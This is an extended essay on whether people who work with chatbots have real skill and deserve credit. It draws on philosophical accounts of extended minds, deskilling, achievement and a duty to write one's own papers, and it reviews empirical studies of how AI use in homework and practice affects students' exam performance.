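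Other researchers study *distributed cognition*, or how people and tools share the work of thinking, rather than asking where one person's mind ends. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* applies this approach to advanced students. The approach fits chatbots well, but it weakens the student's claim to mastery. If she writes well with a chatbot, she can conclude that the partnership is skilled, but not that she is a strong writer herself.

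### The man who moved the stones for AlphaGo

Nyholm offers a way to describe people whose tools are too independent to be part of their minds. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against the world champion Lee Sedol and won four. A DeepMind employee placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and Nyholm asks whether this man had in effect gained the ability to play better than Lee. Nyholm then supposes that the man barely understood Go and that AlphaGo secretly gave him its moves through an earbud, so Lee would have thought he was facing a brilliant player.

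If AlphaGo were part of the man's mind, his mind would have gained a new ability. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that if minds extend beyond the skull, changing someone's surroundings can improve her mind as much as changing her brain can. But AlphaGo seems too independent to be part of the man's mind. Nyholm suggests that it instead made him *artificially intelligent*, in the sense that he could act as if he had an ability he lacked. Nyholm compares him to the man in John Searle's "Chinese room", who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language.

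Nyholm ends up with four ways in which AI might enhance people:

| | AI becomes part of the mind | AI lets people act as if enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| **Individuals** | A person's mind extends into a tool that needs her involvement | A person behaves as if she had greater ability |
| **Groups** | An organised group's shared mind extends into the tool | A group behaves as if it or its members were more capable |

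Nyholm doubts that individuals who act as if enhanced are truly enhanced, partly because they seem to deserve little praise. He finds "as if" enhancement more plausible for groups, because a group's intelligence never belonged to any one member.

The man with the earbud could beat Lee with AlphaGo's help, but that wouldn't make him good at Go. He could hardly confuse the two, because he knows he only moves the stones. The history student has a harder task because some of her essay's quality is due to her choosing the topic, rejecting one outline and rewriting the introduction, and she has to work out how much.

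### Which losses matter

Defenders can admit that people lose something when they use AI. Appiah accepts that deskilling happens and asks which kinds we should mind, since some losses are costly, some trivial and some "oddly generative".

Trivial losses include skills that nobody needs any more, such as sending Morse code, and drudgery such as long division. A neuroscientist Appiah knows uses language models to draft the routine parts of grant proposals and doesn't care if he gets worse at writing them. A loss is generative when it frees people to develop other skills. Once spreadsheets added up the columns, accountants could spend more time on tax strategy and risk. Deskilling can also let more people take part. Chatbots help scientists who struggle with English to write the documents that ethics boards require, which have little to do with the quality of their research.

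Appiah describes two harmful kinds of deskilling. *Erosive* deskilling is the decay of basic abilities with nothing gained in return, including some that people seldom use but need in an emergency. *Constitutive* deskilling is the loss of capacities that make us human, such as judgement, imagination and empathy. Appiah finds this kind the most troubling because it would change who people are as well as how they work.

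The same loss can matter much more to one person than to another. The neuroscientist can let his prose decline because his science does not depend on it. The history student is supposed to be learning how to build an argument and weigh evidence, and Appiah thinks the term paper teaches this in a way that conversation can't easily replace. The neuroscientist also knows what he is giving up, while a student who overestimates her unaided writing can't make the same choice because she doesn't know she is losing anything.

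The defenders have a stronger example in medicine. Appiah puts the fall in the endoscopists' unaided detection rate at six percentage points, but also cites pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI assistance raised detection rates by roughly 20 percent. These figures come from different studies and use different units, so we can't subtract one from the other. Still, a patient has good reason to choose a doctor who uses AI and has lost a little unaided skill over a doctor in perfect practice who works without it. A teacher has less reason to prefer the better essay, because she uses the essay only to teach and assess the student.

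### Calculators and kitchen machines

The calculator, a familiar comparison, ended most people's practice in long division and allowed more of them to do useful mathematics. It is also a good candidate for part of an extended mind. The philosopher Brie Gertler, restating Clark and Chalmers's argument, uses the example of a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses.

The comparison fails because someone using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. She has to turn a question about a mortgage into a sum before she can use the calculator, but she can give a chatbot the question itself. A calculator also performs a fixed operation reliably, so its user seldom needs to judge the answer. The history student can easily take a fluent essay as evidence that she writes well, whereas someone who divides with a calculator is unlikely to conclude that she is good at long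 division.

Even with a calculator or computer, a person can get an answer without understanding it. Appiah tells a story in which the physicist Victor Weisskopf looked at his colleagues' printouts and told them, "The computer understands the answer, but I don't think you understand the answer."

Rummel, Nachtigall and Panadero (2026), in *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook*, prefer to compare AI with a German kitchen machine that chops, weighs, steams and guides its owner through recipes. They describe four ways of using it:

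- A beginner follows the machine's instructions step by step, as a student might hand in an AI-written assignment unrevised.
- A cook with some knowledge changes the recipe, as a student might check and revise a chatbot's text.
- An experienced cook uses the machine's manual functions to attempt more complex dishes, as a student might use AI to brainstorm and evaluate her own work.
- Owners share recipes and ideas online, as a student might develop ideas in dialogue with a chatbot.

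The comparison shows why knowing that someone is "using AI" isn't enough to tell whether they have a skill, and it also illustrates a real benefit of guided use. One working mother told an interviewer that her husband could make only convenience food or Thermomix meals, but the family still had dinner. Rummel and colleagues suggest that AI could similarly help students with special needs or language barriers take part, even if they learned little from the assignment.

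But people usually cook dinner to eat it, and the husband's cooking skill may not matter to anyone, whereas a student writes an essay mostly to learn. The husband can also taste the soup, while a beginner in history may have no comparable way to tell whether an essay is good. The comparison is weakest in the last case, because Thermomix owners exchange recipes with other people, who can learn from them and disagree with them from experience.

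### When the tool is unavailable

Critics can object that an ability which disappears with the internet connection was never the user's own. Clark and Chalmers considered a similar objection, that real thinking must be portable. They replied that people also lose mental capacities when asleep or drunk, and that an occasional interruption doesn't matter if a tool is generally there when needed. They conceded that there might be a problem if Otto often lacked his notebook when it would have been useful.

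The student's claim is therefore weak if she faces exams without AI or wants a job that forbids it, and stronger if she will always be able to use a chatbot. A defender might add that testing her without AI is like testing someone without their glasses. This is a fair reply if the test is meant to predict her work in an office where everyone uses AI, but a poor one if it is meant to find out whether she has learned to construct an argument.

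Appiah adds that not everyone needs every reserve skill. The US Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigation by the stars because it feared an enemy might jam GPS. Most sailors will never need a sextant, but a few who can use one may be enough to guide a fleet if GPS fails. By the same reasoning, a society may need some people, but not everyone, to write well unaided.

This arrangement works only if people know who has the skill. A fleet whose officers wrongly believed they could navigate by the stars would be worse off than one whose officers knew they couldn't, because nobody would see a need for training. Appiah suggests that offices hold regular drills, like a pilot's sessions in a flight simulator, in which people must challenge the machine. Drills without the machine would also show people how much they can still do.

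### Judging work one could not have produced

Appiah argues that skill often moves from producing work to judging it. In a 2024 study, programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent less time writing code and more time checking it. Defenders can say that the history student has likewise moved from writing to editing.

People can judge some things they could not make. Diners recognise good food without being able to cook it, and a person who can't solve an equation may still check a proposed solution by substituting it. A beginner can see whether a program runs, though a program that runs may still contain a serious mistake. A history essay on medieval taxation is harder for a beginner to judge. She can look up whether a source exists, but she needs to know something about the subject to notice that the essay has ignored the best explanation.

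Appiah writes that "collaboration presupposes competence," and knowledge does seem to matter in practice. Rummel and colleagues describe research in which novice writers often revised AI-written texts only superficially, and with less effort than they gave their own drafts. People with more experience of academic writing revised AI texts more thoroughly. The programmers and the history student may therefore be in different positions, since a programmer who learned to code before using an assistant can use that knowledge to check its output.

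Defenders can reply that a person with little competence can still do well by trusting a better system. In another experiment that Appiah describes, people were better than AI at telling similar birds apart, and AI was better at spotting fake hotel reviews. When people made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestions, they did better on the birds than either could alone. On the hotel reviews, they overruled the AI too often and did worse than if they had accepted its answers.

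To know that, they would have had to know how bad they were at spotting fake reviews. A student who edits a chatbot's essay has the same problem, because she has to decide when to trust her own judgement over the chatbot's. Even if skill with a tool is real skill, using the tool well can require knowing how well one would do without it.

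## Whether AI-assisted work earns credit, and what effort is worth

Suppose the defenders are right that writing well with a chatbot is a real skill. A person can have a skill and still take too much praise for a particular piece of work, as a good cook does when she serves a bought cake as her own. Whether the history student can rightly call an essay her achievement depends on what she did to produce it. She might have done any of the following:

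- She pastes in the essay question as a one-line prompt and hands in whatever comes back.
- She asks for a draft and spends two days on it, checking the sources, throwing out two sections and reversing the conclusion.
- She writes the essay herself and asks the chatbot to correct her grammar and tidy a few awkward sentences.

Most people would give her the least credit for the first essay and the most for the third. The main philosophical accounts of achievement support that ranking for different reasons, and those reasons matter when we judge the heavily revised draft.

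### A difficult process, competently carried out

In *Featured Philosop-her*, a post summarising her book on achievement, Gwen Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product. The product need not be valuable in itself, since standing on top of Everest or crossing a finish line benefits nobody. The process must be difficult, and difficulty varies from person to person and with practice. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people. Learning to drive is an achievement, but driving to work a year later isn't.

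The competence requirement rules out a person who struggles towards a goal without understanding what she is doing. Bradford considers a stricter requirement, that the process must reliably produce the result, but rejects it because many real achievements involve luck, such as developing penicillin or winning a race against many skilled runners. Someone who acts competently can take credit for an unlikely success.

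On this account, an essay's quality alone does not make it an achievement, so proof that AI raises students' marks would not show that they achieve more. The account also makes credit depend on who is using the chatbot. A student with severe dyslexia who works all day to get a usable essay from a chatbot may have achieved something, even if a fluent classmate could have got the same essay in ten minutes and achieved nothing.

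### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, adapt Bradford's account and combine it with work by Hannah Maslen and colleagues on when people deserve praise. They weigh four considerations:

1. How valuable is the result?
2. How much did the person contribute to it, other than by luck?
3. How much time, effort, attention and stress did it cost her?
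4. Did she act voluntarily?

None of these is decisive. An amateur forced at gunpoint to finish a marathon has still achieved something. Danaher and Nyholm, unlike Bradford, don't think an achievement has to be hard. If Mozart needed less effort to compose an opera than a weaker composer did, his may still be as much of an achievement. A professional runner may suffer less during a race than an amateur, but her years of training also count as effort. Nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily difficult, and finding an easier way to do something can itself be an achievement.

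Danaher and Nyholm worry that automation will create *achievement gaps*, in which good work gets done but people can take little credit for it. The size of the gap depends on what work is left for people. Engineers who design a car and let robots build it keep the creative part. People who maintain the robots are more like a touring musician's road crew. Warehouse workers who only walk a route planned by an algorithm have the least room for achievement.

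Even people who supervise a machine can lose credit if it works too independently. AlphaGo's programmers built and ran the program, but its moves surprised them, so they can take credit for AlphaGo but not for its moves. A student who types a one-line prompt resembles a supervisor in that she gives the chatbot an instruction, but she chose the essay's arguments no more than the programmers chose AlphaGo's moves, and she didn't build the chatbot either.

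Not everyone thinks these gaps are a serious problem. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, argues that their claim rests on conceptual ambiguities and is less worrying than general concerns about automation. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak claim that automation may create the appearance of achievement gaps from the strong claim that it may reduce people's opportunities overall. A writer who stops drafting her own reports loses one source of achievement, but she is worse off overall only if she finds nothing as good to do instead. Danaher and Nyholm suggest hobbies, sport and art as alternatives, though they admit automation could create gaps there too.

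### More blame than praise

In 2023, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that it is easier to deserve blame for what a chatbot writes than to deserve credit for it. A person can deserve blame for harm she never intended if she was reckless or negligent, but to deserve credit for something good, she must put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay without reading it is therefore at fault if it contains an invented quotation, but has done very little to deserve praise if it is brilliant.

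People who rely more heavily on AI seem to risk more blame and may deserve less praise, as *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, describes such users as "losing on both sides". The same asymmetry would apply to a student who submitted a friend's essay without reading it, but AI makes this situation much easier to get into.

People seem to give less credit for a post produced by a standard chatbot than for one a person wrote. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Participants were told either that Robin had written the post using information from the internet, that a standard chatbot had produced it, or that a chatbot personalised with Robin's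 own earlier writing had produced it. When the post was helpful, they rated Robin's credit from 0 to 100. Robin received about 19 points less credit in the United Kingdom, 25 less in the United States and 12 less in China for using the standard chatbot than for writing the post. A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore.

Participants gave Robin nearly as much credit for using the personalised chatbot as for writing the post unaided, and the differences were not statistically significant. When the post was harmful, the type of chatbot made little difference to blame, although British participants blamed Robin more for using either chatbot than for using none. Since Robin did equally little work on the post with both chatbots, participants may have given credit for the effort Robin had put into earlier writing, much as Danaher and Nyholm count a runner's training. The ratings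 measure how people assign credit and don't establish who has earned it.

### Praise as a test of enhancement

Nyholm also uses praise to help decide whether AI has improved a person or only her results. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* compares two tests. The first is whether a tool enables someone to act in ways that are good or have good effects. The man who placed AlphaGo's stones passes this test, which makes it look too easy. The second is whether the person deserves praise for what she does with the tool, because praise usually reflects a good use of one's abilities. He fails this test, and so does a student who presents a chatbot's essay as her own. Nyholm thinks she could pass only if the chatbot were part of her extended mind and a person could earn praise for what happens in an extended mind.

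If a person deserves praise for what she did with a tool, she probably used some ability well. Failing this test is weaker evidence that she lacks ability. Glasses help a person see better, though nobody praises her for reading a road sign. Similarly, a student who gets no praise for her chatbot essay might still have gained a useful ability, so defenders of AI can accept Nyholm's view of praise and still claim that skill with a tool is real.

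### What the accounts imply for the three essays

None of these philosophers discusses all three of the student's essays, but their accounts have fairly clear implications for each:

| | One-line prompt | Heavy revision of an AI draft | Own draft corrected by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradford | Not an achievement, because it was easy | An achievement if the revision was difficult and competent | An achievement if writing the draft was difficult and competent |
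| Danaher and Nyholm | Very little achievement, because she contributed little at almost no cost | A partial achievement, which grows with her contribution | Almost entirely her achievement |
| Porsdam Mann and colleagues | Almost no credit, but blame for careless errors | Credit for the effort and talent she showed, and blame for careless errors | Nearly full credit, and blame for careless errors |
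| Nyholm's praise test | No sign that AI enhanced her | Praise for her editing, but enhancement only if the chatbot counts as part of her mind | Praise mostly for abilities she already had |

The heavily revised essay is the hardest to judge, because a student could spend two days replacing words with synonyms without making the argument her own. Cao argues that authorship depends on whether a person's own reasons shape the work as it develops. The number of prompts or edits doesn't settle this, and neither does having the final choice between versions. A creator should be able to form new reasons along the way, reflect on them, change the direction of the work because of them, and reject the direction the system suggests.

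By this standard, a student has a good claim to the new argument if she reversed the chatbot's conclusion because she found a source that contradicts it, but not if she spent the same two days asking for new versions until one sounded impressive. Cao is more concerned about people handing over their judgement to AI than about them handing over execution. Someone who can't paint may have subtle observations about other people and use AI to express them. The distinction is harder to apply to an essay, because writers often discover what they think while looking for the right words.

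The corrected draft can also involve more outsourcing than it first appears to. If the chatbot recommends a different structure and a new opening argument, and the student accepts both without asking why, she is following instructions on the most important parts of her essay. She may have less claim to the argument than the student who took a chatbot's draft apart.

Someone who writes only a short prompt may still have contributed a lot to the work. *Authorship without writing*, a preprint on medical and scientific writing, argues that under specific conditions a language model's user can be similar to a senior author in a large research team, even when the model writes complete drafts. Senior authors may guide a project, decide its scope and vouch for its integrity without writing a word. A historian who has spent five years in an archive might reasonably claim credit for an article that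 a chatbot wrote from her findings, but a student who pasted in a question can't if she did no research and didn't check the result.

### Credit without desert

A person can earn credit for a result without morally deserving all the rewards that follow. Danaher and Nyholm compare Bill Gates with a lottery winner to explain what it means to contribute to a result other than by luck, but the example also illustrates this distinction. The winner bought a ticket, and the rest was luck. Gates was lucky too, since he came from a fairly wealthy family and grew up at the right time for the personal computer revolution. But he also worked hard at programming and running a business, so he can take credit for his success even if he is richer than he deserves to be.

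In the same way, the student who reversed the chatbot's conclusion can take credit for noticing the problem, although she may have learned to check sources at a good school her parents paid for. She can rightly be proud of the essay without thinking she is self-made. That doesn't settle whether she deserves a place on the honours list, and someone who shares Sandel's view of merit would want her to remember her luck.

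Marks are usually based on the finished essay, so these distinctions are easy to miss. A student who struggled through a mediocre essay alone may have earned more credit than a classmate who got a better mark with a one-line prompt. The marks would then be unfair to the first student, even if both students judged their own abilities accurately.

### What effort is worth

Effort sometimes has no value in itself. *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2024) gives the example of someone who has to write a summary of a conference trip to get her expenses reimbursed. If a chatbot writes the summary and she checks it for errors, she loses nothing of value.

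Effort can also be a means to skill. Struggling with the structure of an essay may teach a student to build an argument. Someone who valued effort only for this reason would not object to an easier exercise that taught her just as much.

Bradford thinks effort can be valuable even when it teaches nothing. She is a *perfectionist* in the philosophical sense, meaning she thinks a good life involves exercising characteristic human capacities, among which she counts reason and the will. Difficult activities exercise the will, and doing them competently exercises reason, so effort is part of what makes an achievement valuable. On her view, a novelist with nothing left to learn from another draft still has a reason to write it.

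Bradford argues that difficulty is only one value among many, so valuing it doesn't mean people should wash their clothes by hand. Bradford grants that people do choose difficult activities for their own sake, such as baking bread when they could easily buy a better loaf, but thinks anyone tempted to do laundry by hand probably has more valuable things to achieve. Defenders of AI could similarly argue that a student who uses a chatbot may achieve more overall if she spends the evening it saves her on a harder question in the archive, though not if she spends it watching television.

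Danaher and Nyholm would give the washboard example less weight, since they deny that arbitrary difficulty earns extra praise. Whether writing without AI is arbitrarily difficult depends on why someone is writing, so even people who value effort as part of an achievement have to consider its purpose. A student who has to learn to build arguments has a good reason to write without AI, but an engineer filling in a safety form may not.

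### The effort paradox

Psychologists have found that people avoid effort but also value it, a pattern Michael Inzlicht and colleagues call the *effort paradox*. Someone may order food to save time, yet find a meal more rewarding when she has shopped for it and cooked it herself. In the related *IKEA effect*, people find furniture more rewarding when they assemble it themselves.

In *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI* (2025), Yvonne Rogers applies the paradox to students. Rogers accepts that AI can usefully save them effort, for instance when they don't know how to start an essay, but proposes tools that sometimes make them work harder. Students might learn more from such tools and feel a greater sense of achievement.

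Rogers and colleagues tried something similar with 20 people making investment decisions on a simulated trading platform. The first of two AI assistants recommended what to do. The second required people to write down their own reasons, then built on them with comments and suggestions. Participants found the writing burdensome but valued the extra effort. The second assistant also fitted their own thinking better and led to better outcomes, though they liked the first for suggesting ideas they wouldn't have had. The study was small and did not involve essays, and Rogers leaves open whether making students more aware of the value of effort will help them learn and remember more.

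The paradox is also a reason to distrust the feeling of achievement. A bookcase isn't better because its owner put it together, and she was following someone else's design. A student who spends two days on a chatbot's draft may likewise feel that the argument is hers when she has mostly polished the chatbot's. Her pride may encourage her to keep working, but it isn't evidence that she could have written the essay alone.

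Rogers suggests that students could use AI to start an essay, including planning it, and then put more effort into checking and criticising the results. This might suit someone who already knows how to plan an essay, but a first-year student may most need to practise deciding what to argue.

### A duty to write one's own papers

Aylsworth and Castro go further and argue that students are morally obliged to write some papers themselves. The final version of their article appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2024, and a copy is on PhilArchive. They focus mainly on humanities papers in which undergraduates weigh reasons for and against a claim, such as that eating meat is wrong.

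They find the usual reasons for avoiding chatbots incomplete. Using one may be cheating, but a university could change its rules to allow it. Students may lose an ability, but nobody regrets losing the ability to change a typewriter ribbon. Teachers often say that writing is thinking, but that doesn't explain why this kind of thinking matters. Difficulty alone doesn't make work worthwhile either, since counting every blade of grass in a garden would be hard but pointless.

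Aylsworth and Castro begin their own answer with Immanuel Kant's account of human agency. Kant thought that other animals get their ends from nature and instinct, while human beings can step back from their desires and ask which ones are worth acting on. He called this capacity to set and pursue one's own ends *humanity*. Aylsworth and Castro argue that we can't consistently deny its value, because anyone who gives reasons for denying it is already relying on the capacity. Like Kant, they hold that we must respect this capacity in ourselves as well as in others, which includes developing it.

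Most skills are not essential to this capacity. A person who leaves her spelling and her route to work to a machine still decides how to live. If she stopped assessing her own values, she would be giving up authorship of her life. Aylsworth and Castro think humanities papers help students practise this kind of assessment, and they summarise their argument roughly as follows:

1. You have a duty to develop your humanity.
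2. If you come across a good and unique opportunity to do so, and have no good reason to pass it up, you ought to take it.
3. Writing your own humanities paper is such an opportunity.
4. So you ought to write your own humanities papers.

The duty is what Kant called an *imperfect* one, which leaves people some choice, within limits, about how and when to fulfil it. Aylsworth and Castro borrow an example from the philosopher David Velleman about a man who swims twice a week to keep fit, but wakes up one morning and doesn't feel like going. If that is reason enough to stay in bed, he was never really committed to swimming. They think a student who skips a paper without a good reason shows a similar lack of commitment to her own development. University is a special opportunity because students are starting to make their own decisions about how to live, and can get an expert's comments on their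 reasoning.

The history student could fail in this duty without having a false sense of mastery. Whether she has the duty depends on the quality of her course. Aylsworth and Castro accept that assignments must be worthwhile and that teachers must have time to comment on them. The claim that each paper is a unique opportunity also becomes less convincing as a student writes more of them. An imperfect duty might allow her to miss the thirtieth such opportunity, particularly if the paper covers much the same question as the others.

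Another objection is that the argument rules out too much ordinary help. Aylsworth and Castro say that the ideas in a paper must come from the student. Taken literally, this would exclude a paper whose best point came from a book, a tutor or a conversation with a friend, and few good papers would meet that standard.

The best reply is that the duty protects the student's own weighing of reasons, wherever they come from. Aylsworth and Castro imagine a student, Ray, who hasn't read John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. His classmate Rosa dictates an entire paper on it, and he writes down every word but can't explain what it means. Ray has not written the paper. A book that challenges his view would be different, because he would have to decide whether it was right. So the duty forbids help that takes over a student's judgement, whether it comes from a person or a machine, and allows help that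 gives the student something to judge. This agrees with Cao's view that the origin of an idea doesn't settle who the author is.

But the same reply also permits some uses of chatbots. If a tutor may raise objections to a student's draft, it is hard to see why the student's duty to herself would forbid her from asking a chatbot for them. Aylsworth and Castro still favour a thorough ban for at least some assignments, including on rephrasing awkward sentences. They argue that light use provides cover for heavier use, and that students who give in to temptation may deceive themselves about how much they rely on the chatbot. These are practical reasons for teachers to impose a ban. A student who kept to light use would break her teacher's rule, but she could still have done all the reasoning that her duty to herself requires.

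## Whether students who study with AI learn less

In arguing that students should write their own papers, Aylsworth and Castro assume that students lose something when a chatbot does the work. Researchers have tested that assumption mainly on other kinds of study, such as mathematics practice, reading and weekly homework. When tested without a chatbot, students who had worked with one scored lower than their classmates in some studies and higher in others.

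### Practising with a chatbot

Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes a trial at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session, students practised material their class had already covered and then took an exam without AI.

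Everyone could use a textbook and course notes while practising, and the control group had nothing else. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give the answer when asked. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent, but students who had used it scored 17 percent lower than the control group on the mathematics exam. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of that loss. Both tools used the same model, so this is evidence against the view that AI always weakens the students who study with it. But students who used GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than classmates who had only a textbook.

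Even a few minutes of AI help can hurt people's performance once the help is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In one, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had given up.

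That 17-point gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but almost anyone could solve three with AI. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, so more weak solvers remained among the AI users. They fixed this in a larger trial by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points, 71 percent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a trial with reading comprehension questions, the AI group got 76 percent right and the control group 89 percent.

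How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the larger fractions trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. However, people chose how to use the chatbot, so these groups may have differed from the start. Those who ignored it solved 89 percent. Ignoring it could not have taught them fractions, so they were probably better or more determined to begin with, even though the three easy questions at the start had not shown it. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

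Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the chatbot away, so they can't say whether the losses would have lasted a day. People may also have been less willing to work once they were used to instant answers, but no worse at fractions. A randomised trial reported in André Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025) is more relevant to mastery because it tested undergraduates' retention 45 days later. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that coursework done with AI can cause lasting losses.

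### Two and a half years of homework

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers a much longer period, with 30 months of records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in central China. These students chose their own AI tools, such as the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek, and used them as they liked. Hardly any had started using them in 2022, but about 80 percent had by June 2025.

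The students did their weekly homework on a digital platform that recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment. Every month they took closed-book exams in all their subjects. Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 percent and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their exam scores had fallen by 20 percent of the average. If the average mark had been 70 out of 100, that would be a loss of 14 marks.

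Strömberg and colleagues also looked at high school and university entrance exams. These cover several years of work, so the losses took longer to appear. Students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24 percent lower on the high school exam and 18 percent lower on the university exam. The average loss among all AI users was only about 7 percent, because many had started recently.

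Losses on the monthly exams varied a great deal:

| | Fall in monthly exam scores |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | 27% |
| Mathematics and science | 22% |
| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |
| Top third of students by earlier scores | 24% |
| Bottom third | 16% |
| Students who used AI for up to an hour a week | 5% |
| Students who used it for five hours or more | 30% |

The strongest students lost the most, possibly because they had been getting more out of their homework. Younger students also lost more than older ones. Teachers told the researchers that the older students had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI.

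Most of this looks like never-skilling, because the monthly exams test material that students have only recently met.

### Whether AI caused the losses

Strömberg and colleagues could not assign students to use AI at random. They relied instead on the fact that students started at different times, and used a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose some students began using AI in October 2024. The researchers compare the change in their exam scores between September and a later month with the change over the same period among students who never started:

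effect of AI = (change among users) − (change among never-users)

If the users' average fell from 100 to 82 while the never-users' average rose from 100 to 102, the estimated effect would be −20. The researchers repeat this calculation for every starting month and average the results. Subtracting the never-users' change removes the effect of anything that changes both groups' scores equally, such as a hard exam. The method gives the right answer only if the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI.

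The records give that assumption some support. Before they started using AI, users scored within about 0.2 percent of students who never used it, and the two groups' scores rose and fell together. The groups were also similar in family income, sex and parents' occupations. The losses can't be due to teachers changing their own exams, since students also lost about 23 percent on exams that were the same across the county.

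A weakness is that students reported their own starting dates, sometimes years afterwards. Teachers told them to look up when they registered for each app, but the researchers don't know whether the students did. If the reported dates were too late, scores should have begun to fall before them, which didn't happen. Dates that were too early would make the decline look slower than it was, without changing its eventual size.

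The earliest start dates are harder to explain. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that students who said they had started in September or October 2022 had lost about 25 percent of the average mark after five months, more than later starters lost in the same time. But ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022, and Doubao in August 2023, so it is unclear what Chinese teenagers could have used to do all their homework in October 2022. If these students really started later than they said, the loss took even less than five months.

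The comparison group may also have been unusual in ways the records don't show, since only about one student in five had never used AI by June 2025. For example, strict parents might both forbid AI and make sure their children keep studying.

Other events in students' lives when they started using AI may also have lowered their scores. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, points out that many Chinese parents leave home to find work and that their children's results suffer. If some of those children turned to AI when their parents left, the losses caused by their parents' absence would look like an effect of AI. Strömberg and colleagues answer that scores almost never fall so far for other reasons. Only five students who were not using AI lost 20 percent within six months, even though most students were not using it in 2022 and 2023. Demombynes accepts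 that such events can't explain the whole result, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

The losses are very large by the standards of education research. They amount to 1.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary, while Demombynes cites a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. The losses look so large partly because researchers measured them against the variation in students' averages over seven to nine subjects. Those averages vary less from student to student than scores in a single subject do, so the same fall equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 standard deviations.

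Even that is a large loss to attribute to less time on homework, since students saved only two to three hours a week out of more than 40 hours of study, or about 5 to 6 percent. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that these students probably had AI do other schoolwork too, and learned less in class because they had practised less. Both are plausible, but the researchers could not observe either directly. The evidence that AI lowered these students' scores is strong, but I expect the loss to be smaller in many other places.

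### Doing the homework or handing it over

The students who lost most seem to have outsourced their homework to chatbots. Strömberg and colleagues did not see what students typed into their chatbots, so they inferred this from how long the homework took. Students who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished in less than 50 minutes and half in less than 45. These fast workers got very high homework marks, similar to chatbots' scores on comparable questions, but very low exam marks.

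This makes homework a poor guide to what students know. Among students who did not use AI, those with better homework marks also did better in exams. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher homework marks did worse in exams, because the best homework tended to come from students who had relied most on AI and learned least.

Some AI users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment. They got about the same exam marks as non-users who spent the same time, but higher homework marks, which suggests they were using AI for the homework. Their scores before they started using AI had been close to average, so they were not simply the strongest students.

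Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this group. According to *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay fiercely critical of AI in schools, The Economist took the results to mean that AI can make learning more productive for people who use it intelligently. The essay objects that these students did no better in exams than students without AI. It also reports Strömberg as saying that more than five months after starting, only four AI users were still spending over 65 minutes on their homework.

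The group shows that students can use AI without falling behind in exams, but not that AI helped them learn. Their homework time may also reflect other things, such as a watchful parent or a better idea of how to study with a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that spending longer on homework would undo the losses. A student who doesn't know how to learn with a chatbot might learn nothing in the extra 20 minutes.

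### Word problems and graphs

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, US researchers Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. They studied ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Most of the team work for McGraw Hill, which publishes ALEKS. The platform does not record whether students use AI, so the team compared word problems with graph problems. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

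The team analysed 3.2 million records of student learning on the platform between 2015 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, students spent steadily less time on word problems relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, this relative time fell by 27 percent among college students, 31 percent among high school students and 9 percent among middle school students. Fifth-graders, who were probably less free to use AI on their own, showed no detectable change.

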